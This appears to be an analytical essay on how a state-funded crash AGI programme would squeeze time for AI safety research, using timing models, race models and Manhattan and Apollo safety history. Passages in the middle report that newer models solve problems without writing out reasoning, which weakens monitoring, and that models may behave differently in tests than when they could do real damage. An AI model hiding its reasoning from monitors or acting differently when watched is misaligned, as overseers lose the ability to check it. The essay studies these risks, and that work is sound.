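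Berg and Ho were less sure about serial work. Before a very large training run, developers do a series of smaller ones to check that their methods still work at greater scale, and they need each result to plan the next. Berg and Ho suggest this partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. A project that tried to grow 500-fold in two and a half years would have to rush these tests or skip some.

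The estimate also depends on strong political support and a steady supply of chips. A war over Taiwan might persuade the government to start a national project, but it could also cut off the factories that make most advanced chips. The estimate excludes the rise in prices that such a large buyer would cause. Two years of growth in compute may not bring two years of progress towards AGI, which may also require new ideas and suitable data.

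Private spending has risen since then, and the $650 billion planned for 2026 is more than two and a half times the annual budget of this imagined project. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the companies' figure includes ordinary computing and data centres abroad. Still, a government that spent as much as Apollo did would no longer dominate the field. Under the formula, adding the project's $244 billion a year to the $650 billion saves six months.

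Pooling could still save more time, as long as several companies divide the compute between them. By the formula, a developer that suddenly had four or five times as much compute would finish its five-year schedule 21 to 23 months early. That is an upper estimate, since the formula leaves out what the developer already learns from its rivals' work. The gain would come only once, and to get it the government would have to take computers away from paying customers, whose money helps fund the next data centres.

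### Whether a government project is likely

The best-known official proposal for such a project is still the Manhattan-style programme that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed first among its recommendations in November 2024. The commission wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating. In practice, this would look more like the Apollo programme, which relied on contractors, than the secret laboratory at Los Alamos.

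Two years later, Congress has not created the programme, and the Pentagon's published requests do not include one. The AI Arsenal would give the military its own computers, but the leading developers would keep their staff, their models and their separate plans.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would pay little attention until AI's capabilities became impossible to ignore, and would then move quickly. He argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence from foreign spies or be trusted to control it alone. He expected companies to take part, perhaps much as defence manufacturers work with the Pentagon, and the core researchers to move to a secure site.

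The period he forecast has only just begun, so the lack of a project in 2026 does not refute him. Some of what he described is visible. The head of US intelligence now leads the federal task force on AI, and officials talk openly about the danger of coming second. But nobody has moved researchers to a secure site or pooled the companies' compute, and the largest AI request has stalled in Congress.

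Michael told the Senate that "capital formation", the ability to raise private investment, is one of the things keeping the United States ahead of China. An official who believes this has little reason to replace private investment with public money, so his testimony gives some support to *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, which argued that a state need not run the industry that supplies it.

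Aschenbrenner would reply that money was never the main reason for a government project. A government might take control to stop theft or to keep such a powerful technology out of private hands. Those motives could become much stronger after a major security breach or a sudden Chinese advance. American spending on the atomic bomb also stayed small for years before it rose more than a hundredfold, so one year's budget is weak evidence about the next.

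The cost does limit the form a project could take. Ten times the technology firms' planned capital spending, the low end of Levin and Maas's range for a crash programme, would be $6.5 trillion a year, or about a fifth of US GDP. A government that wanted to get ahead of the whole industry could not outspend it, so it would have to take charge of what the companies already have.

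## How a faster schedule changes the time for safety research

Let C now be the years of development left at the present pace and D the years of safety work left, with a and b still the factors by which funding speeds up each. The earlier condition for safety research to finish in time becomes

D/b ≤ C/a

Suppose that AGI is ten years away and that eight years of safety work remain, so researchers have two years to spare. A crash programme then makes development four times as fast and safety research twice as fast. AGI now arrives in two and a half years, but the safety work takes four, so the researchers are a year and a half short. They can finish only five of the eight years of work before AGI arrives, so they would need to do the other three before the programme starts.

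The next table keeps C at 10, D at 8 and a at 4, and changes only b.

| b | Time the safety work takes | Position when AGI arrives | Work needed before the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 5.5 years short | 5.5 years' worth |
| 2 | 4 years | 1.5 years short | 3 years' worth |
| 3 | 2.7 years | 2 months short | 6 months' worth |
| 3.2 | 2.5 years | Just in time | None |
| 4 | 2 years | 6 months to spare | None |

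The argument holds only if b is smaller than a. In this example it must be more than 20% smaller, because the researchers began with two years to spare. Even equal speed-ups cut that margin to six months. The smaller margin matters for anything that does not speed up with research, such as passing a law or finding out that a safety method fails after months of use.

A fourfold speed-up is also far more than the US government has proposed to pay for. By the speed-up formula, the AI Arsenal raises *a* to about 1.02, and adding spending equal to NASA's peak share of GDP raises it to 1.1. Suppose safety research did not speed up. The researchers in the example would still finish before AGI in both cases, but they would finish after AGI if one developer got four or five times its present compute, which raises *a* to about 1.6.

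The use of AI in research has recently sped up AI development more than any of these. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing almost twice as fast as a year earlier, according to iXBT's *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели* (2026). Much of the increase came from the company's use of its own models in research. A developer can therefore get close to a = 2 without military funding.

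### Whether safety research speeds up less

A government could create a gap between a and b by funding only capability research. Preventing that gap would not take much money, because safety research is much smaller. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. If a crash programme split its money between the two kinds of research in the same ratio, safety research would get about 9% of it, and both budgets would grow by the same factor.

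A developer can also move compute from capability research to safety research. In Gan's model, halving the compute for capability research slows it by only about 30%. Moving five percentage points of compute to safety research would double safety researchers' compute and slow capability research by about 5%.

Some people have asked for much more than 5%. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years. That promise was smaller than it sounds, because a fifth of the compute a company had in 2023 is a small part of what it needs a few years later.

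Multiplying both budgets by the same factor still might not speed up both kinds of research equally. Suppose that funding for each rises 100-fold and λ is 0.5 for both, but that 30% of capability work is serial, compared with 60% of safety work. The formula then gives a speed-up of 2.7 for capability work (a) and 1.6 for safety work (b). If ten years of development and eight years of safety work remained at the original pace, AGI would now arrive after 3.7 years, while the safety work would take 5.1 years.

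According to a reader's comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has argued that work on an unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people than work on a safe one, and that unsafe AGI also gains more from extra compute. The claim about dividing the work is most plausible for theoretical safety research. A proof that a system will keep its goals while it redesigns itself might need a long series of results, each resting on the one before. But a hundred people can test a model for dangerous behaviour at the same time. How much safety research has to be done in sequence depends on which kind turns out to be necessary.

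*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Toby Ord, 2014) compares the value of early and late work. Ord thought that deep research might need a long sequence of stages, which would be a reason to start early. But he was least certain about this factor, and the business examples he knew of suggested that such work needs a head start of a couple of years at most. If that also held for safety research, a programme as long as the Manhattan Project would leave just enough time.

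The supply of researchers is a more immediate limit, because new doctoral students would qualify too late to help, but a company can reassign people who already know how its models work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, having already moved dozens. Most of those already moved had worked on training models or running them for customers. The company also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

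Moves like this both raise b and lower a, but they may work better for some tasks than others. Part of Anthropic's effort was computer security, including repairs to more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Experienced engineers can probably take on that work sooner than research into a model's goals. The delay is slightly longer than the four weeks that the AI Arsenal might save, although it affects only one company. Anthropic also expects to recover some of the time through smaller research projects that it has not stopped, according to iXBT.

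AI could make the shortage of people less important. Claude led 26% of the research and development on Anthropic's models in August 2026, up from none in February, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 AI agents did research and engineering at the company that month, so moving a hundred people changes only part of its research capacity.

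These figures cover model development in general and do not show how well AI does safety research. If AI does both kinds of work equally well, b will rise with a. There is some reason to expect a gap, because a capability experiment often produces a score within hours, while a model that seems safe in a test may behave differently when it could do real damage. People also need to check an AI system's safety research especially carefully if the system is studying itself or a closely related model.

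Developers can limit this effect by waiting before they use new models in research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a model much more capable than its predecessor to develop later flagship models. Anthropic has agreed to try a two-week delay. A representative of CivAI told reporters that both periods were too short to prevent a sharp acceleration.

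### Early work and late work

Safety research done later can study systems closer to the dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

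If Amodei is right, a year of safety work on recent models completes more of D than a year of work did in 2023. That weakens the case for starting long before the trigger. It also makes a crash programme more damaging, because the programme shortens the period when safety research is most useful, when models are close to AGI but not yet there. If that period would have lasted two years, a fourfold speed-up reduces it to six months. An early start cannot fully make up for the lost time, because researchers cannot run experiments on those models before they exist.

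More capable models may also be harder to inspect. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer, which helps only if the model writes out the important steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers who wait for more capable models to study may therefore lose one of their best tools for inspecting them.

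Ord had general reasons for leaving much of the work until later. The main one, which he called nearsightedness, was that it is hard to tell what form a distant problem will take. A researcher who spends ten years on AI safety might find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI research would have solved it anyway. He thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

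He recommended starting with work that improves or multiplies later work, including finding out which problems matter, training people and recruiting others. He guessed that an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of labour later. He also wanted some early research, because it would show whether the risk was credible and help to attract academics. Surveys of experts at the time suggested that researchers had 25 to 35 years. A crash programme could cut that period short, when the field had trained many people but finished little research.

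Uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for direct research. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) starts from the premise that we know little about how hard the safety problem is. If it might take ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more researcher-year therefore adds more when the total will be small. The total will probably be smaller if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem.

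Cotton-Barratt compared the value of work on AI that arrives within 20 years with the value of work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The comparison multiplies three ratios:

value (soon)/value (later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant present work will be to it, and r is the total effort it will receive before the deadline. A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed how the early case compares with the later one. Their median guesses were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that it would receive a tenth of the total effort. Work adds more where less is being done, so the last ratio counts as 10, and multiplying the three gives 3.3. By these guesses, work on the early case was about three times as valuable,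 even though that case was less likely.

The guesses varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total effort alone. The answer also changes if present work attracts more work in future. In a second model, where the field grows in proportion to the work already done, the later case is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was probably between the two models.

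The same reasoning suggests how much weight to give to a crash programme. In the example at the start, researchers can do ten years' worth of work before AGI without a programme and five years' worth with one. An extra unit of work is then twice as valuable in the crash case. If a programme has a one-in-ten chance of happening, it deserves about 18% of the weight in planning, and if the chance is one in three, it deserves half. This assumes that present work is equally relevant to both cases. Much of it will be useful in either one, so researchers need not always choose between them.

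Donors also have to choose when to spend their money. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models a fund that can pay for research now or invest the money and grow. In the model, if there is an even chance of AGI within ten years, the fund spends 5% of its money a year in the first decade. If the median date for AGI is around 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year. If the median is a century away, the fund spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. A much shorter schedule therefore calls for faster spending, but not for spending everything at once.

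The model assumes that money turns into research instantly, which makes waiting look safer than it is. In a discussion of the model, its creator tried applying it to people's time, assuming a 20% return on recruitment. The result was that everyone would recruit until 2050, the median date of AGI in that example. If a crash programme brought AGI forward by ten years, it would arrive before that field had done any research. The creator doubted that the calculation treated labour correctly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later model, concludes that donors should probably spend more now.

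Ord argues in a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, that there is not enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates with a portfolio of work. For safety research, that would include some projects that help if AGI comes in two years and others that take ten years to produce results.

A short horizon changes what researchers choose to study. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had tried to explain fully how its models work. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Much of this research involves monitoring models for bad intentions they do not express in words, and finding the causes of bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change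 a year earlier, which Neel Nanda and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Military funding did not cause either shift. Lindsey gives the needs of present-day safety work as a main reason, and the team had also found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms. But researchers would face this kind of choice after a trigger. If they expect AGI in three years, an eight-year project is useless to them unless they can get part of its benefit early. Dropping it can free time for more useful work but still leave a problem unsolved that only the longer project could have solved.

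All these plans depend on how much a year of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models developers who take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts at almost everything. A regulator caps the monthly risk of losing control of AI and allows at most a year's delay, so the developer has 30 months. In that time, safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be.

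At Gan's central estimate of productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months with all the developer's compute. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan estimates, 30 months is not enough, whatever the developer does. The central estimate is based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on data. A related paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), treats a simple case in which a given share of compute produces safety knowledge at a constant monthly rate. In that case, b stays at 1 however fast capability advances.

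In Gan's model, starting with safety work can lower the chance of catastrophe. Compute quadruples every year, so a developer that spends the first year on safety can then follow the original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety work. At the lowest productivity for which such a plan meets both limits, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. A crash programme instead uses new compute to advance capability as soon as it arrives.

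### How rivalry reduces safety effort

Developers may also neglect safety work that they have time to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry could lead to this, with n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

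A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in skill matter much more than any advantage from skipping precautions.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team lowers s by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to a safe rival. But the team also adds x to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

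se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, no team cuts safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which grows with the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e).

When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams cut safety the most, because they have little hope of winning otherwise. When all teams know each other's capability, the leader bases its level of safety on its lead over the second team. If the lead is Δ, the leader sets s at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for some example values.

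| Teams | Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In this model, the race is always at least as safe when teams don't know about capabilities as when they do, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

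State funding could raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose that five companies are racing with an enmity of 0.5, that µ is 1, and that nobody knows how capable any team is. The chance of disaster is 60%. If two hostile governments then take over the field, each with one project, n falls to 2 and e may rise to 1. In that case the risk falls to 50%, because having fewer teams lowers the risk by more than the greater enmity raises it. If the governments raise enmity to 1 but leave all five companies racing, the risk rises to 80%.

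These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that every team understands the danger and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. It also leaves out time, so its teams have no deadline and extra years would not make them more careful.

Early research could still help here. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards kinds of AI in which taking risks brings little advantage. A safety method that is ready to use and barely slows development would have a similar effect, since a team would gain little by leaving it out. This is a reason to start early whether or not a is larger than b.

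### The case that faster development is safer

Acceleration could reduce the total danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why faster technological progress can lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. People spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and they become rich sooner, which makes them willing to give up more for safety. Risk may then rise and later fall as technology advances, as pollution does in some accounts of industrial growth, and faster progress would bring the safer period sooner.

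The time spent at each level matters because some risks build up year by year. A world with large nuclear arsenals runs some risk of nuclear war every year, even if nobody invents anything new. Economists call this state risk. If progress towards a remedy is twice as fast, people are exposed to the risk for half as long. Transition risk comes from inventing or trying something new. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn in which a few are deadly. Drawing faster brings a deadly ball sooner but does not change how many balls people draw.

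Transition risk can also rise with speed if people who hurry make more mistakes. Suppose, at the present speed, state risk contributes 0.20 to the total hazard and transition risk contributes 0.05, and doubling the speed doubles the transition risk of each advance. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
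|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 2 times | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 4 times | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 8 times | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 35% |

In this example, going twice as fast is safest, and going four times as fast is no safer than keeping the present speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more generally, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that when haste makes transitions more dangerous, the safest growth rate may be finite but is always above zero if there is any state risk. The December 2025 version of their paper concludes that the safest rate "is typically positive and may easily be high". This counts against stopping technological progress, but it does not show that a crash programme is safe.

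The 2024 version covers an acceleration that affects all sectors equally, which is close to the case in the C and D model where a equals b. A military programme that speeds up one technology and leaves the means of controlling it behind is different. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first mechanism could still apply to such a programme, but only if safely built AGI would reduce other dangers.

The argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* that greater wealth lowers risk is harder to apply to a crash programme, which may finish before people become much richer. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found no clear long-run productivity gain from defence research. Even if wealth does grow, it lowers risk only if governments use it well. According to the paper's abstract, a sufficiently extreme policy failure could outweigh the benefits of speed. A race in which each side knowingly cuts safety might be such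 a failure.

Other growth models are less favourable to speed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that if AI runs the economy and does nothing to reduce existential risks, faster growth raises the yearly risk of extinction. It also finds that a planner who is more than moderately averse to risk would accept very little danger in return for growth, however much faster the economy would grow. According to *AI acceleration*, the economist Chad Jones reached a similar conclusion, but found that people might accept more danger if AI could greatly lengthen their lives.

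A faster schedule lowers the total risk of catastrophe only if it prevents more risk from other threats than it adds by cutting safety work. The crash programme in the first example brings AGI forward by seven and a half years. For a rough calculation, suppose that other threats carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and that a safe AGI would remove them all. The programme then prevents about 0.75 percentage points of risk. The slower schedule is safer if leaving three years' worth of safety work undone raises the chance that AGI itself causes a catastrophe by more than that. If other threats carried a 1% chance each year, the programme would prevent about 7 percentage points, and the faster schedule might be worth the danger.

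## Safety work inside the atomic bomb and Moon programmes

The atomic bomb and Apollo programmes show how scientists and engineers have treated safety under a deadline, though nobody can yet say how much safety work an AGI programme would leave undone. Both programmes took some remote dangers seriously but overlooked some dangers that were simpler and better understood.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

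In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, met a small group of physicists in Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. Edward Teller pointed out that an explosion would create unprecedented heat on Earth. He worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would make more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned. Hydrogen in the oceans might burn similarly.

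Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, thought a bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer still travelled from California to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium research in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed experiments to confirm that a bomb was safe. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity.

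Such a fire can spread only if it releases energy faster than it loses it. The fusion of two nitrogen nuclei releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts. Hot air also contains electrons, which give off X-rays, and these escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The physicists compared the two rates:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

If the factor stays above 1, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that every close collision led to a reaction. Even then, the factor was about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees, whereas a real bomb heats the air to a few million degrees.

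These figures come from LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, 13 months after the first bomb test. The wartime calculations probably took a similar approach. LA-602 concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge built an accelerator to make the measurements that Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data. They found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Teller's group had assumed, so the early calculation had erred on the safe side. But the United States had tested its first bomb and used two more several years before Oak Ridge made these measurements.

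Ord gives the scientists credit for checking, but criticises the conditions in which they did it. Secrecy ruled out the external review that an ordinary academic paper gets. The physicists also wanted their country to have the bomb, which could have made them too easily satisfied with the calculation. Ord suggests that a second team could have analysed the problem independently and a "red team" could have looked for the best arguments against going ahead. Either would have taken a few physicists away from other work, but probably not for long.

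If Teller had been right, a careful American team could not have removed the danger alone, because a German test could have caused the same disaster. The Germans had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer recalled that Heisenberg gave him no final answer on whether a chain reaction would certainly stay under control.

Outside review matters most when a calculation gives a very small risk, because the chance of a mistake may then be much larger than the risk itself. Let p be the chance of disaster if the calculation is sound, q the chance that it contains a serious error, and r the chance of disaster if it does. The total risk is

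(1 − q)p + qr

Suppose p is one in a million, while q and r are both 1%. The total risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated risk. A more precise value of p would hardly change the total, but a second team that found most of the serious errors would lower it greatly.

### Castle Bravo

Ord thinks a 1954 test shows how large q could be. On 1 March the United States detonated Castle Bravo, an experimental hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The scientists had expected about 5 megatons according to Ord, or 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

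The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on energy from lithium-6 and treated lithium-7 as inert, but Ord says that lithium-7 contributed more of the energy. That may not be the whole explanation, since the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says that exactly how and why the scientists miscalculated remains classified.

Fallout reached several inhabited atolls within hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat fell ill or were contaminated. One crew member died that September, possibly in part because of the radiation.

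The best estimate of Castle Bravo's yield was badly wrong, but the actual yield did not exceed the upper limit given for safety planning. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the designers had given that limit as 15 megatons on 18 February 1954. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test, had based the distances for aircraft on an even higher figure, which may have saved lives.

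This makes Bravo weaker evidence against the ignition calculation than Ord suggests, because that calculation also relied on worst-case assumptions. But Bravo also points to a different weakness, since the planners had allowed for a bigger bomb and still misjudged where its fallout would land. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have received fallout even at the expected yield, because the size of the cloud depends only weakly on the size of the explosion.

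The team was ready by the end of February, and the winds would have been somewhat better on the 27th or 28th, but it had orders not to test before 1 March. Alvin Graves, the scientific director, later complained that he would rather have prepared the bombs early and fired them when the weather was suitable. A fixed date can therefore make a test more dangerous even when nobody is rushing.

### Radiation and the criticality accidents

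The Manhattan Project set up a health division in Chicago in 1942, before Fermi's reactor ran. Its doctors could use existing limits for X-rays and radium, and staff wore film badges that recorded their exposure. Nobody had experience with plutonium, but doctors could compare it with radium, which had killed factory workers who painted watch dials in the 1920s. They first allowed 5 micrograms of plutonium in a worker's body, and cut this to 1 microgram in 1945.

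Earlier safety research was clearly valuable to the bomb project, although the people who did it did not know about plutonium. Some of the project's own research was indefensible. Its doctors and their successors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947, almost all without informed consent, to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it.

Scientists at Los Alamos took greater risks with their own safety. They placed neutron reflectors by hand around a plutonium bomb core to measure how close it was to becoming critical. Plutonium is critical when each atom that splits causes, on average, at least one more to split. Reflectors make this easier to reach by sending neutrons back into the plutonium.

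On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a young physicist, dropped a tungsten-carbide block while building a reflector around a 6.2-kilogram core. The core briefly went critical, and he died on 15 September. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold a beryllium shell slightly open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) says that one purpose of the experiment was to train Slotin's replacement so that Slotin could return to peacetime research.

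The Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) attributes both accidents to stacking a reflector by hand. Fermi had warned Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he continued. According to the New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016), the war put speed ahead of safety, and researchers built assemblies by hand because they could change them quickly.

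Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin had another nine months to change his methods. A deadline may explain why the dangerous practice began, but it can't explain why the practice continued after the first death, when managers still failed to require proper controls.

After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos stopped doing experiments of this kind by hand. In April 1947 it opened a facility with a control room a quarter of a mile from the plutonium. Five years later, a calculation error there caused a burst with about five times as many fissions as Slotin's accident, but it harmed nobody because the operators were far away. Los Alamos had protected them with distance and some machinery, without needing a scientific advance.

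Secrecy created a similar danger at Oak Ridge. Workers stored enriched uranium without knowing what it was for, or that water could help it go critical. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the problem on a visit, and Los Alamos then sent Richard Feynman to explain it. The project's rules had kept the physics from managers, who could improve the storage once they understood it.

### Locks and safety devices on nuclear weapons

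A nuclear weapon has to work when its owner wants it to and at no other time. In August 1945 the crew that bombed Hiroshima loaded the bomb's explosive charge after take-off, because a crash with the charge already loaded might have destroyed their base, but the Nagasaki bomb had to be fully assembled before take-off.

The main safeguards arrived over the next half-century.

| Date | Safeguard | Years after Hiroshima |
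|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Bombs with a nuclear core that the crew could insert in flight | 4 |
| 1962 | Presidential order for coded locks on US weapons in NATO countries | 17 |
| 1968 | Numerical limits on the chance of an accidental detonation | 23 |
| 1977 | First weapon with the modern electrical safety system | 32 |
| 1990s | Comparable code controls for missiles on submarines | About 50 |

The 1968 standard allowed a one-in-a-billion chance that a weapon would detonate unintentionally over its lifetime in normal conditions, and a one-in-a-million chance in an accident such as a crash. The system introduced in 1977 keeps electricity away from the detonators unless it receives a specific signal. It also contains parts designed to fail early and harmlessly in a fire.

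By 1961 the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons. That January a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from detonating.

Progress on safety was uneven. From the late 1950s the military adopted weapons with the core permanently sealed inside. These were quicker to use but lost the protection of keeping the core separate, so designers had to ensure that an accidental explosion at one point in the surrounding charge would produce almost no nuclear yield.

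Test devices could be less safe than finished weapons. Kunkle and Ristvet note that the bombs for the 1954 Castle tests lacked the safety features of production models. Planners had considered dropping some from aircraft, which would have greatly reduced the fallout, but the aircraft would have had to take off near Honolulu. The director of Los Alamos called that idea "a very dubious one".

Most of the delay in the table came after the wartime crash programme ended. Coded locks used fairly ordinary engineering, but commanders worried that the locks might stop a weapon from working when it was needed. The delay was therefore due more to neglect than to a shortage of time. Earlier research would have helped only if somebody had also had the authority to make the military use the results.

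### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown when a fire started in their capsule. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, which makes many ordinary materials burn fiercely. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. All three men died. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it.

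NASA's review board thought faulty wiring had probably started the fire, though it could not find the exact spot. The manufacturer, North American Aviation, had delivered the capsule with 113 significant engineering orders incomplete, and another 623 orders followed. Apollo's programme director had criticised the company in 1965 for delays and poor workmanship.

The board listed six conditions that had led to the disaster, including flammable materials and poor provision for escape. The unfinished work suggests that schedule pressure also contributed, though the board did not list it. Gene Kranz, a flight director, later blamed the whole team, including himself, for putting the schedule first. NASA had also used pure oxygen on every earlier crewed flight without a fatal fire, which encouraged a false sense of safety.

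Engineers replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. No astronauts flew in an Apollo capsule until October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. The first landing still took place in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline.

The redesign delayed the programme by less than those 20 months, because engineers could rebuild the capsule while others finished the rest of the system. The Saturn V rocket first flew in November 1967 and the lunar lander in January 1968, both without a crew. Safety work doesn't have to delay a project if it runs in parallel with a slower task. But NASA redesigned the capsule only after three people had died, and it could do so because the accident had left the programme intact. A developer might not get a second attempt after losing control of an AGI system.

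### When safety and speed went together

At Hanford, workers who extracted plutonium from reactor fuel had better protection than those who experimented with it at Los Alamos. The first extraction plant began operating in December 1944. Operators ran and repaired the equipment from behind thick concrete walls, using cranes and periscopes. The fuel was too radioactive for people to work beside, so the plant could not have produced plutonium without remote control, and DuPont had to solve the safety problem to meet the deadline.

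A large design margin also saved time. DuPont's engineers built the first large reactor with 2,004 fuel channels, although the physicists had asked for 1,500. In September 1944 the reactor shut down soon after it started, because fission was producing xenon, which absorbs neutrons. The engineers solved the problem by loading fuel into the extra channels. Without those channels, the project might have had to rebuild its reactors in the last year of the war.

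Hanford's neighbours had less protection than its workers. Radioactive iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so storing used fuel for longer would have made it much safer to process. To get plutonium sooner, operators dissolved the fuel early and released more iodine into the air. A crash programme may therefore deal thoroughly with dangers that would stop production but give less attention to harm to people outside it.

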